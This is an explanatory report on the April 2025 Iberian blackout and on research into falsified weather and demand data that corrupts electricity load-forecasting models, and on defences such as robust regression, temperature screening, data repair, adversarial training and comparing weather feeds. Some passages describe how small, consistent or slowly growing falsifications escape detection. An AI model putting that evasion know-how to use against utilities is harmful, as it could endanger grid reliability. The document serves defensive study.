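Suppose the generators on an isolated grid running at 50 hertz store 100 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy. If plants producing 2 GW fail, the frequency initially falls by half a hertz per second and could reach 49 hertz in two seconds unless automatic reserve responds. A forecast error that grows evenly to 2 GW over four hours adds only about 8 MW a minute, which other plants can easily cover as long as some still have spare capacity.

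Frequency is practically the same across a connected grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, differs from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the generators and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment on the grid. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, as Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains. A power line does both:

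net reactive power = a × voltage² − b × current²

Here a and b depend on the line. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much reactive power but produces about the same amount. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage. Operators can lower it by connecting large coils called shunt reactors, which absorb a fixed amount of reactive power, or by running conventional power plants that adjust their absorption continuously.

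### Ninety seconds in Spain

Wind and solar farms were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity. Most of them absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when their output fell. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had scheduled ten conventional plants to control the voltage, but one in the southwest broke down the evening before. According to the Spanish government's report, the operator kept another plant running for voltage control in the south, but only until 2 a.m.

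At 12:03 and again at 12:19, power and voltage swung back and forth for several minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces the first swings to a solar plant in Badajoz whose controls had probably malfunctioned. Operators calmed the swings both times by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica asked for a gas plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

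The table combines the panel's timeline with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltage rises. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, small wind and solar plants lose 208 MW, and net demand on local networks grows by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW |
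| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects, and the grid collapses |

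By 12:33:18 the grid had lost about 2.5 GW, less than the sudden 3 GW loss that continental Europe's operators jointly prepare for. But the voltage kept rising and more plants disconnected. As replacement power flowed in, exchanges with France went from almost zero to imports of 3.8 GW in about 22 seconds, according to Red Eléctrica.

That was more than the connection could sustain. The power that flows between two regions depends on how far the generators in one are ahead of those in the other, measured as an angle:

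power flow ≈ maximum flow × sin(angle)

The flow increases until the angle reaches 90 degrees. Beyond that, the lines carry less power as the angle widens, so the region that is short of power slows down even more and the two regions fall out of sync. During the blackout, protective devices then disconnected the lines, which kept the collapse from spreading to France.

People could not have intervened in time. Protective devices act on local measurements, often within a fraction of a second, and every disconnection changes the voltage and power flows at other plants. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for just 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Europe's official scale for grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds.

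### Why automatic load shedding failed

Automatic load shedding is the last defence against falling frequency. Relays around the grid measure the frequency and disconnect demand in steps as it falls. In Spain, the first step, at 49.5 hertz, disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps that fill reservoirs. The second, at 49.3 hertz, disconnected another 588 MW. Starting at 49 hertz, the relays also disconnected factories and ordinary customers. If these cuts reduce demand to match supply, the frequency stops falling.

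The relays in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers as designed, but this made the voltage problem worse. Those customers no longer absorbed reactive power, and the lines that had served them carried less current. More plants disconnected, so supply fell along with demand. The direct-current line also kept sending 1,000 MW to France until the final second.

The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More energy stored in spinning generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

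Red Eléctrica puts much of the blame on power companies. It reports that conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that other plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood. The panel found both problems too, but it also criticised how the grid was set up. Staff had to switch Spain's shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Spanish rules also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on the main grid, which left little or no margin before plants could disconnect. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator, CNMC, opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and power companies, according to Bialek.

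### Whether a forecast error contributed

The panel does not list an error in forecasting demand, wind or solar output among the causes. Wind and solar output was normal for the season. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that planning checks before the event had found enough generating capacity for the expected demand. The Spanish government's investigators gathered about 133 gigabytes of data to look for signs of a cyberattack, which the panel does not list as a cause either.

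Operators saw unexpected demand shortly after 12:22, when local networks were drawing about 845 MW more than normal from the main grid. Red Eléctrica attributes most of the increase to small solar installations that had switched off or reduced their output, which it could not observe directly. A better weather forecast would not have predicted these changes.

Red Eléctrica uses expected demand and exchanges with other countries to decide how many conventional plants it needs for voltage control, so a false forecast could in principle lead it to schedule too few. Higher demand would have loaded the lines and steadied the voltage in April 2025, according to CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), so the dangerous conditions would differ from those of a winter shortage, when demand is high. Overestimating demand on a sunny day could hide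 a coming voltage problem, but it could also help by bringing more conventional plants into the schedule. No published attack study appears to have tested which effect is larger.

### How a false forecast could end in a collapse

A forecast error usually gives operators far more warning than they had in Spain, where the grid lost synchronism 22 seconds after the first large disconnection. In South Australia, for example, demand exceeded the forecast for hours before the operator ordered load shedding.

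For a false forecast to cause a collapse, operators would first have to miss the shortage until it was too late to start more plants, and the shortage would then have to use up the reserve. Lines would also have to be so heavily loaded that losing one overloaded others. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW and each is carrying 600 MW, the failure of one puts 1,200 MW on the other, which then disconnects too. Operators normally limit flows so that the grid can survive the loss of any one line or plant. Finally, something would have to fail before operators could restore that margin.

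| Condition | Real events with honest forecasts | Simulations with false data |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage noticed too late | South Australia, 2017 | Assumed in the Swiss simulations, where nobody checked the forecast during the day |
| Reserve exhausted | South Australia and Winter Storm Elliott, where plant failures also contributed | Load shedding on the seven-plant grid |
| Lines overloaded | A link in South Australia exceeded its safe limit | One day on the 118-point test network |
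| Further failure and collapse | Neither event | Reported for some test grids, but without clear evidence of a blackout |

The Iberian blackout shows how quickly a cascade can spread, but it began with a voltage problem on a grid that had plenty of power. The idea that a shortage would lead to a collapse therefore remains conjecture.

Automatic load shedding would probably work better in a winter shortage than it did in Spain. On a cold evening, heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and voltage tends to be low, so cutting demand would support both frequency and voltage. But low voltage can also cause a collapse, which is why the Australian operator limited imports through Murraylink in 2017. Frequency relays might not prevent such a collapse, because voltage in one area can collapse while frequency is still close to normal.

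### How a grid restarts

Most large power plants need electricity to start because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a blackout, operators begin with plants that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones, a process called a black start. Each plant supplies a nearby line and then a few customers, forming a small island of working grid. Operators enlarge the islands, match their frequency and voltage, and join them. They can also import power from a neighbouring country that still has it.

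Spain and Portugal used both methods. Part of the connection between France and Spain was working again at 1:35 p.m., according to ENTSO-E (2025). Portugal's two black-start plants failed at first and succeeded only at 4:11 and 5:26 p.m. A line from Spain reached the Portuguese grid at 6:36 p.m. and sped up its recovery. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m. By 7 a.m., 99.95% of Spanish demand was being met again.

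Several electrical islands in Spain failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore these regions from neighbouring ones. The panel found that telephone failures, trouble starting the black-start units, and solar output that operators could neither see nor control slowed the work. It recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and communication systems that work for at least 24 hours without outside power.

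Demand forecasts matter more during a restart because the islands are small. An unexpected 10 MW of demand is trivial for a country consuming 25,000 MW, but it is a tenth of the total on a 100 MW island. Operators also can't measure demand in a district without power, so until they reconnect it, they lack one of their best checks on a false forecast.

Demand is also unusually high just after reconnection, because refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners that would normally take turns all run at once. Engineers call this cold load pickup and often describe it with a formula:

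demand = normal demand × (1 + a × e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the time since reconnection, a is the size of the initial surge, and τ determines how quickly it fades. For homes reconnected in the morning, one set of measurements gave a = 1.33 and τ = 11.5 minutes. A neighbourhood that normally uses 1 MW would then draw 2.33 MW at first, about 1.5 MW after 11.5 minutes and 1.1 MW after half an hour. If the forecast of normal demand is too low, the forecast of the surge will be too low by the same proportion.

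### False forecasts during a simulated restart

In *Cyber Resilience of Three-phase Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Adversarial Attack*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) tested whether false weather data could spoil the restart of a local network. They used a standard test network with 123 connection points, which a planning program divided into four sections and restored in up to four stages. Each section had one lead source that adjusted its output to balance supply and demand, while the other sources ran at outputs fixed in advance.

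The simulated attacker altered the weather data used to forecast demand at seven connection points. One program made a restart plan from the false forecasts, and a second checked whether the plan would work with the true demand. A section failed if the second program could not find a way to supply that section's customers within the network's limits.

All four sections passed the first stage. One failed at the second stage, two failed at the third, and one recovered completely. The forecast errors were small. In the section that failed at the second stage, the forecast was 2,822 kilowatts (kW) and true demand was 2,844 kW, a difference of 22 kW, or 0.8%. In the two that failed at the third stage, the differences were 9 and 6 kW.

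One stage earlier, a 21 kW error had caused no trouble in the first of these sections, when the lead source could be set to any output up to its maximum. From the second stage on, the simulation limited how much that output could change between stages, to keep the frequency stable. The failures therefore depended on how far the lead source could adjust its output as well as on the size of the error.

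This makes the results weak evidence about attacks in particular. Unaltered forecasts are rarely accurate to within 1%, especially after a blackout, so a plan this rigid would probably fail without any tampering. Chao and colleagues assumed that the unaltered forecasts were perfectly accurate and did not test ordinary errors. They also did not simulate a second blackout. A plan that failed the check was unworkable as written, but operators might still have rescued it by adjusting the other sources. The planned order of reconnection was the same with true and false forecasts.

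Chao and colleagues propose giving the fixed sources a larger share of the work early on, so that the lead sources have more room to adjust later. They also recommend keeping fast reserve available and choosing plans that are very likely to work across a range of possible demand, including deliberately misstated demand. They did not test how well these safeguards would work or how much they would slow the restart. Operators could also measure each district's demand as they reconnect it and use the readings to correct the forecast for the next district. Other researchers have developed this method for larger grids.

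## Demand forecasts that tolerate corrupted data

A power company can protect its demand forecasts by choosing a model that gives little weight to implausible data, screening temperatures before the model uses them, replacing suspect values, or comparing several weather feeds. These defences work well against large, careless changes, but an attacker who keeps every false value within the normal range is much harder to stop.

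### False demand records

The earliest experiments tested training-data poisoning, in which false records distort the model itself. Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, multiplied randomly chosen values in a history of hourly demand by random factors. They fitted four kinds of model to the altered history and used each to forecast another year. They gave the models that year's actual temperatures, so any extra error came from the false history rather than from bad weather forecasts.

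Support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set size, was the most robust. Multiple linear regression, which adds up the effects of temperature, hour, weekday and month, was a close second. A neural network came third, and fuzzy interaction regression, whose coefficients are ranges instead of single numbers, came last. All four gave unsatisfactory forecasts once the attack was large. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Hong (2017) called the study the first to formally address cybersecurity in demand forecasting research. It predates the Swiss simulations, which the Swiss researchers also believed to be the first.

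Luo, Hong and colleagues tested two of these models again in a follow-up, *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (2022), along with two established robust methods and a new model of their own. They fitted each model to two years of hourly demand from 20 zones and forecast the third year. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error when they raised past demand by the average amounts in the headings, though individual changes varied widely.

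| Model | Unaltered records | 40% of records raised by 50% | 70% of records raised by 50% | All records raised by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 5.2% | 17.4% | 32.5% | 12.8% |
| Support vector regression | 6.3% | 6.9% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Reweighted least squares (robust) | 5.3% | 5.2% | 29.2% | 12.7% |
| Least absolute errors (robust) | 5.3% | 5.2% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| New weighted model (robust) | 5.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 11.3% |

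Lowering the demand figures in past records makes forecasts too low, which is more dangerous than making them too high. When the researchers altered 70% of the records, cutting recorded demand by 30% on average, linear regression's error rose to 22.0% and the new model's only to 7.7%. The same attack on New England's total demand data gave errors of 19.1% for linear regression and 4.9% for the new model.

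### Why it helps to limit the weight of extreme records

Ordinary regression minimizes the sum of squared errors. A record that is wrong by 1,000 MW therefore counts as much as 100 records that are each wrong by 100 MW, and it pulls the fitted curve towards itself. If the regression minimizes the sum of absolute errors instead, the same record counts only as much as ten of the others.

The difference is like that between an average and a median. Suppose demand in five similar hours was 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 MW, and someone doubles the last value to 2,040 MW. The average rises from 1,000 to 1,204 MW, but the median stays at 1,000 MW. The median fails once someone has raised more than half of the values. The least-absolute-errors model broke down at roughly the same point, with an error of 6.0% when half of the records were altered and 10.4% when 60% were.

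The new model goes further. It first makes a rough fit using absolute errors, then gives each record a weight:

weight = e^(−|error − median error| / median deviation)

Here a record's error is the size of the gap between it and the rough fit, and the median deviation is the typical distance between these errors and their median. If the median error is 40 MW and the median deviation is 20 MW, a record with an error of 50 MW gets a weight of 0.61. A record with an error of 400 MW gets a weight of about 0.00000002, so it has practically no effect on the final model.

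Luo and colleagues acknowledge that genuine records can also receive low weights. In the same example, an error of 140 MW gives a weight of less than 0.01. Demand may well be that far from the usual pattern on a rare, bitterly cold morning. A robust model could therefore discard the few records that would help it forecast the next such morning. A shortage of those records was already a problem during Winter Storm Elliott.

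The method also relies on the false records being scattered. When Luo and colleagues raised 70% of the records by the same average of 50% but halved the spread of the changes, the new model's error rose from 9.6% to 28.3%. False records that agree with one another look like the normal pattern, which makes the genuine ones look like outliers. The robust models also had almost no advantage when every record was off by a moderate amount, with all five models having errors of 11% to 13% (last column of the table).

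A patient attacker would therefore make small, consistent changes to many records. *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting* (Liang, He and Chen, 2019) showed that calculated changes to training data could corrupt both linear regression and neural networks, even when a program removed outliers first. The attack worked with false demand, false temperatures or both, according to *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of such attacks on power systems. The review found less research on poisoning than on attacks against models already in use, and fewer proposed defences, because most researchers assume that training data are secure.

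Song and Wang (2025) warn in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* that many recent robust models also fail when a deliberate attack corrupts a large share of the data. Their model is designed to avoid discarding genuine records. On unaltered New England data, it was as accurate as a standard linear model, with an average error of about 4.1%, so this kind of protection need not make everyday forecasts worse.

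### Screening temperatures

A company can screen a temperature reading by comparing it with those from neighbouring stations and with the station's own recent readings, and by checking whether actual demand matches what that temperature should produce.

The comparison with neighbours has to allow for local differences. Suppose a station is usually 1°C cooler than the median of its neighbours, and this difference typically varies by 0.8°C. If the neighbours' median is 6°C, the station should read about 5°C. A reading of 6°C would pass, but 9°C would trigger an alarm because it is 4°C above the expected value, five times the typical variation.

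The comparison with recent readings flags temperatures that change too fast, like the jumps at Charles de Gaulle, or that stay exactly the same for hours, which often means the instrument is broken.

The comparison with demand works backwards from electricity use to temperature. Sobhani (2017), in *A Load-Based Temperature Prediction Model for Anomaly Detection*, developed it in these steps:

1. Fit a model that estimates the temperature from demand, the hour, the weekday, the month and holidays. It needs separate equations for cold and warm weather, because people use more electricity in both.
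2. Estimate the temperature for every hour in the archive and calculate how far each recorded temperature is from the estimate.
3. Flag every hour in which this gap is larger than the average gap plus one standard deviation.

To test the method, Sobhani raised randomly chosen temperatures in two years of hourly data by a fixed percentage of their Fahrenheit value. At 60°F (16°C), a 5% increase is 3°F (1.7°C). The table shows the results with a tenth of the temperatures altered, including a demand forecast's error before and after removing the flagged hours.

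| Change in temperature | False readings missed | Genuine readings flagged | Forecast error before screening | Forecast error after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 6% | 6.07% | 6.06% |
| 10% | 41% | 5% | 6.43% | 6.18% |
| 20% | 14% | 4% | 6.80% | 6.13% |
| 40% | 4% | 2% | 7.49% | 6.12% |

Over two years, or about 17,500 hourly readings, the method would have caught some 350 of the 1,750 false readings with the 5% change and wrongly flagged about 950 genuine ones, so nearly three out of four alarms would have been false. It also worked less well when more of the data were false. With 40% of the temperatures altered by 40%, it missed 28% of the false readings, probably because so many large gaps raised the threshold.

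Screening can't detect changes smaller than the uncertainty in its own estimates. Sobhani's best temperature estimates were off by an average of 2.4°F (1.3°C), and those for New England by 4 to 7°F (2.2 to 3.9°C). Yet Chen and colleagues distorted the Swiss demand forecast with changes of at most 1°F (0.6°C). Jiao, Tang and colleagues also note in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method* that extreme outliers are easy to find but carefully designed changes can escape detection. A lower threshold would catch more of these changes but also flag more genuine readings.

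Sobhani's method flagged 3% to 8% of the hours in New England's real temperature records, which were mostly sound. Removing those hours improved the demand forecast for only 32 of the 56 combinations of zone and weather station, not much better than chance. The method did find obvious faults, such as temperatures that stayed flat for several hours.

Sobhani's best model for the demand check uses demand from three hours before to three hours after a reading, so it can check archived readings but not a forecast for tomorrow.

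Suppose an attacker raises the temperatures in an archive by a further 0.1°C each day, at every station. After 30 days the readings are 3°C too high, but the stations still agree with one another and no reading changes suspiciously fast. The demand check would miss the error in many individual hours, but electricity use would exceed what such mild weather should require more and more consistently. Adding up these gaps over several weeks could reveal the attack. However, a harmless change, such as a growing number of electric heaters, could produce the same pattern. A company that assumed the harmless explanation might retrain its models on the false archive, and the demand check would then learn the false relationship too. Luo and colleagues list slowly growing errors and false weather data among the attacks that still need research.

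### Repairing suspect data

Removing suspect values leaves gaps, which can also do damage. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, simulated an attacker who blocks weather data instead of falsifying them. Their forecaster used temperature, humidity, air pressure, cloud cover, and wind speed and direction, and replaced any missing value with that variable's average. Blocking selected values lowered the demand forecast more than falsifying values did within the limits tested. An attacker who knew that a company deleted suspect temperatures could create gaps by sending obviously false ones. Xu and Teng found that training the forecaster with the most harmful gaps made it significantly more robust.

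A better repair estimates the missing value from the remaining data. *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions Through Dynamic Data Repair* (Zhou, Canady and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a simulated local network with 109 customers. The repair program is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short summary and then rebuilds the input from that summary. After training on genuine data, it rebuilds normal patterns well and abnormal ones badly. The program repeatedly hides a random part of the meter readings, rebuilds the whole set, and replaces readings that differ too much from the rebuilt version. It does this at three levels of sensitivity. When the true demand becomes known an hour later, it gives more weight to the level that worked best.

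The simulated attacker knew both the forecaster and the detector, and could change the readings of some meters by up to 20% each. With 40% of the meters altered, the mean squared error rose from 0.126 to 0.921, and the best repair reduced it to 0.267. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) rose to 2.7 times its normal level and fell to about 1.5 times after repair.

How well the repair worked depended on its settings. When the program hid 20% of the readings at a time instead of 10%, the error with 40% of the meters altered reached 0.994, worse than with no repair. False alarms contributed to the error, since each one replaces a genuine reading with an estimate.

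*Electric load forecasting under False Data Injection Attacks using deep learning* (Moradzadeh, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues, 2022) combines an autoencoder and a forecaster in one system. On data from the local grid of Tabriz, Iran, this system was the most accurate of the methods compared, both with ordinary noise and with false data designed to escape detection.

Zhou and colleagues repaired corrupted meter readings in data that was still mostly genuine. Their method should also work for one false thermometer among many. But if an attacker controls the whole weather feed, the program would have no genuine temperatures from which to rebuild the false ones, and would have to rely on past demand and the calendar.

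### Training against an attacker who avoids the alarm

Adversarial training doesn't require finding the false values. In *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues applied a simplified version to a demand forecaster because most robust methods deal only with extreme values. They multiplied randomly chosen inputs by random factors once, before training, instead of searching for the most harmful changes in every round. This takes much less computation, and their tests showed an improvement. But random changes are a poor substitute for calculated ones, which did nearly all the damage to the German wind forecast.

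The most direct test against a patient attacker is in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026). Anand and Pappas trained a model to forecast one large customer's consumption up to 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours, with a mean absolute percentage error of 6.5%. They then trained it further on false data from an attacker who knew the model and the alarm system and increased the changes only as long as no alarm went off.

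They tried two alarms. One compared incoming data with earlier forecasts and produced two or three false alarms a year. Attacks it missed still raised the average error to 2.3 times its normal level, even after adversarial training. The other used an autoencoder and produced four or five false alarms a month. Attacks it missed raised the error to nearly five times normal.

Anand and Pappas nevertheless consider the autoencoder the better choice, because the forecast moved less per unit of change in the data. That is a fair measure of the model's sensitivity, but total error matters more to a power company, and the attacker could make much larger changes before the autoencoder raised an alarm.

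The study does not report how the original model would have done against the same attacks on this customer's data, so it's unclear how much the training helped. On three other datasets, covering traffic, river flow and births, the training reduced the error under attack by 3% to 16%. All these attacks changed past values of the series being forecast. A demand forecaster that also used weather data would give an attacker more inputs to alter, but the company could check the weather data against outside sources.

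### Comparing three weather feeds

A company with three weather feeds can use the median temperature for each place and hour. For example, if feeds A, B and C forecast −2°C, −1°C and −1.5°C for a winter evening in France, the median is −1.5°C. If someone adds three degrees to one feed, the median rises to −1°C at most, but if they add three degrees to two feeds, it rises to at least 1°C.

| Situation | Feed A | Feed B | Feed C | Median | Average |
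|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | −2°C | −1°C | −1.5°C | −1.5°C | −1.5°C |
| C is false | −2°C | −1°C | 1.5°C | −1°C | −0.5°C |
| B and C share a false source | −2°C | 2°C | 1.5°C | 1.5°C | 0.5°C |

With one false feed, the median rises by only half a degree. At 2,400 MW per degree, the company would underestimate demand by up to 1,200 MW, compared with 2,400 MW if it used the average. Making feed C even warmer would not raise the median further, because the median can't exceed the warmer of the two genuine forecasts.

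If B and C take their data from the same source, one break-in falsifies both. The median then rises by the full three degrees and hides 7,200 MW of demand, which is worse than the 4,800 MW error from the average. A program that discarded the feed that disagreed with the other two would throw away the only correct forecast.

Feeds from different vendors may rely on the same thermometers, as those from both of the Australian operator's suppliers did in 2017, or start from the same weather centre's global forecast. A company could ask its vendors where their data come from and count feeds with a common origin as one. If that leaves only two, the median is the same as the average, but a large disagreement between them is still a useful warning.

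The median is the best of these defences against a patient attacker, because waiting doesn't let the attacker move it any further. An attacker can still make small coordinated changes. In the example, an attacker who controls feed C can place the median anywhere between −2°C and −1°C, or half a degree either side of its true value. That is close to the 0.6°C that was enough to distort the Swiss forecast. To do this for many cities and hours, the attacker would need to know what the other feeds were going to forecast. Combining the median with adversarial training could reduce the remaining risk.

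### Use by power companies

Many forecasters do basic data cleaning. Luo and colleagues report that several winners of international demand forecasting competitions removed outliers before fitting their models. Weather data seem to get less scrutiny. *Temperature anomaly detection for electric load forecasting* (Sobhani, Hong and Martin, 2020) reports that many power companies buy temperature data from commercial vendors, and that many forecasters trust these data completely even though they can still contain many defects. In 2025, Chao and colleagues still described public weather data as a weak point in demand forecasting.

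The US Department of Energy has funded some of the research, including the anomaly detection method in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting* (Yue, Hong and Wang, 2019). It is unclear whether any grid operator uses robust regression, automatic data repair or adversarial training in its daily forecasts. Researchers tested these methods on archived or simulated data, and operators have good reason not to publish details of their defences.

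## The EU cybersecurity agency's demand-forecasting scenario and the rules in force

Every defence against corrupted data makes forecasts less accurate, takes time or costs money, so a power company has to decide which ones its forecasts need. In 2023 ENISA worked through that decision for a hypothetical electricity supplier that forecasts consumption and renewable output a day ahead.

The supplier gets free weather data from public services, and a neural network uses them to forecast renewable output. To forecast consumption, ENISA chose SARIMAX, a statistical method that projects daily and seasonal patterns forward and adjusts them for outside factors such as holidays. Temperature is not one of those factors, so false weather data would distort only the renewables forecast.

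### Whether to switch off a suspect model

ENISA rated how much the supplier depends on four security properties.

| Property | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity (nobody has altered the data) | Critical | False data or a badly trained model could lead to serious over- or underproduction |
| Confidentiality | Critical | Household consumption data reveal people's habits |
| Traceability | High | The supplier must be able to tell who changed what |
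| Availability | Low | Half a week without the model is tolerable, because staff can go back to the old methods |

By these ratings, a missing forecast does much less harm than a false one. Staff who suspect tampering can switch the model off while they investigate, and they don't need proof first. If p is the probability that the forecast is false, switching off is the cheaper choice when

p × cost of following a false forecast > cost of working without the model

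Suppose a false forecast would cost €20 million and a few days without the model would cost €200,000. Switching the model off then makes sense if the probability of tampering exceeds 1%.

This reasoning depends on how accurate the old methods are, which varies with the weather. If the fallback is to reuse last Tuesday's demand and the temperature has since dropped by five degrees, a French forecast could be 5 × 2,400 = 12,000 MW too low. That is larger than the 7,200 MW error from a false three-degree change. Half a week is also longer than the two days in which Winter Storm Elliott caused all its load shedding. The low availability rating is reasonable for an ordinary week, but a supplier can't rely on it during a cold spell.

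An attacker could also exploit a policy of switching the model off quickly. They could send obviously false data just before a cold spell, which would push the supplier back to its weaker method when it most needs an accurate forecast. A better fallback is to run the same model on a second weather feed and schedule some extra plants until staff have found the cause. Staff would also need to practise the old methods occasionally, because few will remember them after several years of relying on the model.

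### Threats and controls for weather data

ENISA lists ten threats, most of which concern household privacy. Only two could disrupt electricity production, a disruption ENISA rates as high in severity. In one, an attacker breaks into the system's components, including the interface that delivers weather data. In the other, someone poisons the training data, either through hacked smart meters or through access to the supplier's central data store.

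In ENISA's main example of poisoning, hacked meters report abnormal consumption and the model learns to overestimate demand. Overestimating is usually less dangerous than underestimating, and ENISA says the impact would be greatest if the supplier produced too little. ENISA does not list adversarial inputs, the subject of the Swiss and German simulations, as a separate threat, although an attacker who broke into the weather interface could supply them. Many of the recommended controls therefore protect the training data better than the live feed.

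| Control | Purpose | Trade-off ENISA names |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of weather providers' interfaces | Find flaws that would let someone alter the data | Hours of downtime, and updates that could cause forecast errors |
| Encrypted transfer | Prevent changes on the way to the supplier | None |
| Consistency and outlier checks | Catch implausible values | Delays when there are many alarms |
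| Comparison of several sources | Limit the damage if one source is false | Combining sources can introduce errors |
| Training on many years of data | Dilute a small number of false records | Old weather patterns may no longer be typical |
| Several models trained on different years | Limit the influence of one poisoned model | Lower accuracy, because recent data are the most representative |
| Replacing a week of summer weather with winter weather | Find a model that no longer reacts normally | None |
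| Restricted access to the model's documentation | Make a tailored attack harder | Staff may take longer to fix a fault |

ENISA accepts several of the delays in the last column because the supplier can manage without the model for a while. The same controls would be harder to justify for a forecast that operators update every few minutes.

Training on a longer archive and averaging several models both work well against a short episode of poisoning, because they dilute its effect. Thirty days of false records make up 8% of a one-year archive but less than 2% of a five-year archive. If one of five models forecasts 10% too little and the others are right, their average is only 2% too low. Neither measure helps much if the weather feed used for daily forecasts is false, because all five models would read the same false weather.

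The seasonal swap can find a model that ignores the weather, but it would miss one that has learned to treat every day as three degrees milder than it is, because that model would still react strongly when winter replaced summer. Encryption cannot help if the data were already false when the weather service sent them.

The yearly audit may be hard to arrange. A power company can require one in its contract with a commercial vendor, but a national weather service that gives data to thousands of users for free has little reason to let each of them inspect its systems. Comparing sources doesn't require anyone's permission, so it is probably the most useful item on the list for a company that relies on public data.

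### When the model "only assists"

ENISA judges that the harm from false data is smaller because the model "only assists" and people make the decisions. Those people also have other information, such as the minimum energy the supplier must produce.

A minimum like that would expose an absurdly low forecast but not a believable one. At France's 2025 peak of 88 GW, a forecast 7.2 GW too low would have shown about 81 GW, a normal level for a cold evening. To correct it, staff would need information from outside the model, such as meter readings or a second weather forecast, and enough time to act.

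Human supervision does not guarantee a timely response to forecast errors. In South Australia in 2017, demand ran above the forecasts all afternoon, but nobody ordered the idle turbine at Pelican Point to start in time.

Human review is also limited in ENISA's own scenario, even though the forecasting system "only assists" the people who decide how much power to buy. The supplier retrains its models automatically every week, and a new version goes into use if it passes automated tests. False data could therefore affect the model within a week without anyone having looked at them. If the tests use data from the same archive, the poisoned version might even score better than a clean one.

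The judgement fails altogether where a program acts on the forecast automatically. Suppose a company controls 100,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each, 500 MW in total, and a false forecast predicts a sunny day. Its software skips the overnight charge, the day turns out cloudy, and the batteries are empty when demand peaks in the evening. Heating in buildings could add to the problem, because a controller given a false forecast of a mild morning starts late and then runs at full power just as people are getting up.

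Such errors are limited because a thermostat measures the actual indoor temperature and a battery controller tracks how much energy is left. Different manufacturers also use different software and weather feeds, so their devices would not all have the same error. The risk is greatest when one company controls many devices using one feed.

Public figures for 2026 show how much equipment could act automatically, but not how much of it follows weather forecasts without human review. Australia's home and business batteries, for example, total 2.2 GW, about seven times the demand error in South Australia in 2017. But many home batteries store surplus solar power and release it when the household needs it, which takes no forecast. The output of the 5.4 GW of French solar panels whose owners use their own power also depends on actual sunlight rather than a forecast.

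In control rooms, AI still seems normally to advise staff rather than act on its own. Most of the European Commission's examples of AI in electricity supply describe programs that work alongside people, such as one that warns of an impending outage and leaves the switching to the control room. The examples are meant to explain a law, so they are only weak evidence of what operators use.

Any restriction on automation would also have to take its benefits into account. In *The use of AI for improving energy security*, Spurling, Wyatt and colleagues found research showing that AI on customers' premises can strengthen energy security, for instance by moving consumption to other hours. A battery fleet that a false forecast could empty might also help cover an accidental forecasting error. Spurling and colleagues advise governments to check whether existing rules adequately cover AI in energy.

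### Who the rules cover

In December 2026 no major set of rules deals specifically with falsified weather data. Four sets come close.

| Rules | Legal force | Demand forecasting software | Weather vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Outside, according to draft guidelines | Outside |
| EU electricity cybersecurity code | Binding, but authorities are still putting it into effect | Inside, if a covered company needs it for an important process | Inside only as a critical service provider |
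| North American cybersecurity standards | Binding | Usually outside, if it works a day ahead | Outside |
| Official guidance on AI in industrial control | Voluntary | Inside, if it influences equipment | Addressed only indirectly |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used as safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 15 requires these systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against training-data poisoning and adversarial inputs. As written, these requirements closely match the attacks on forecasting models.

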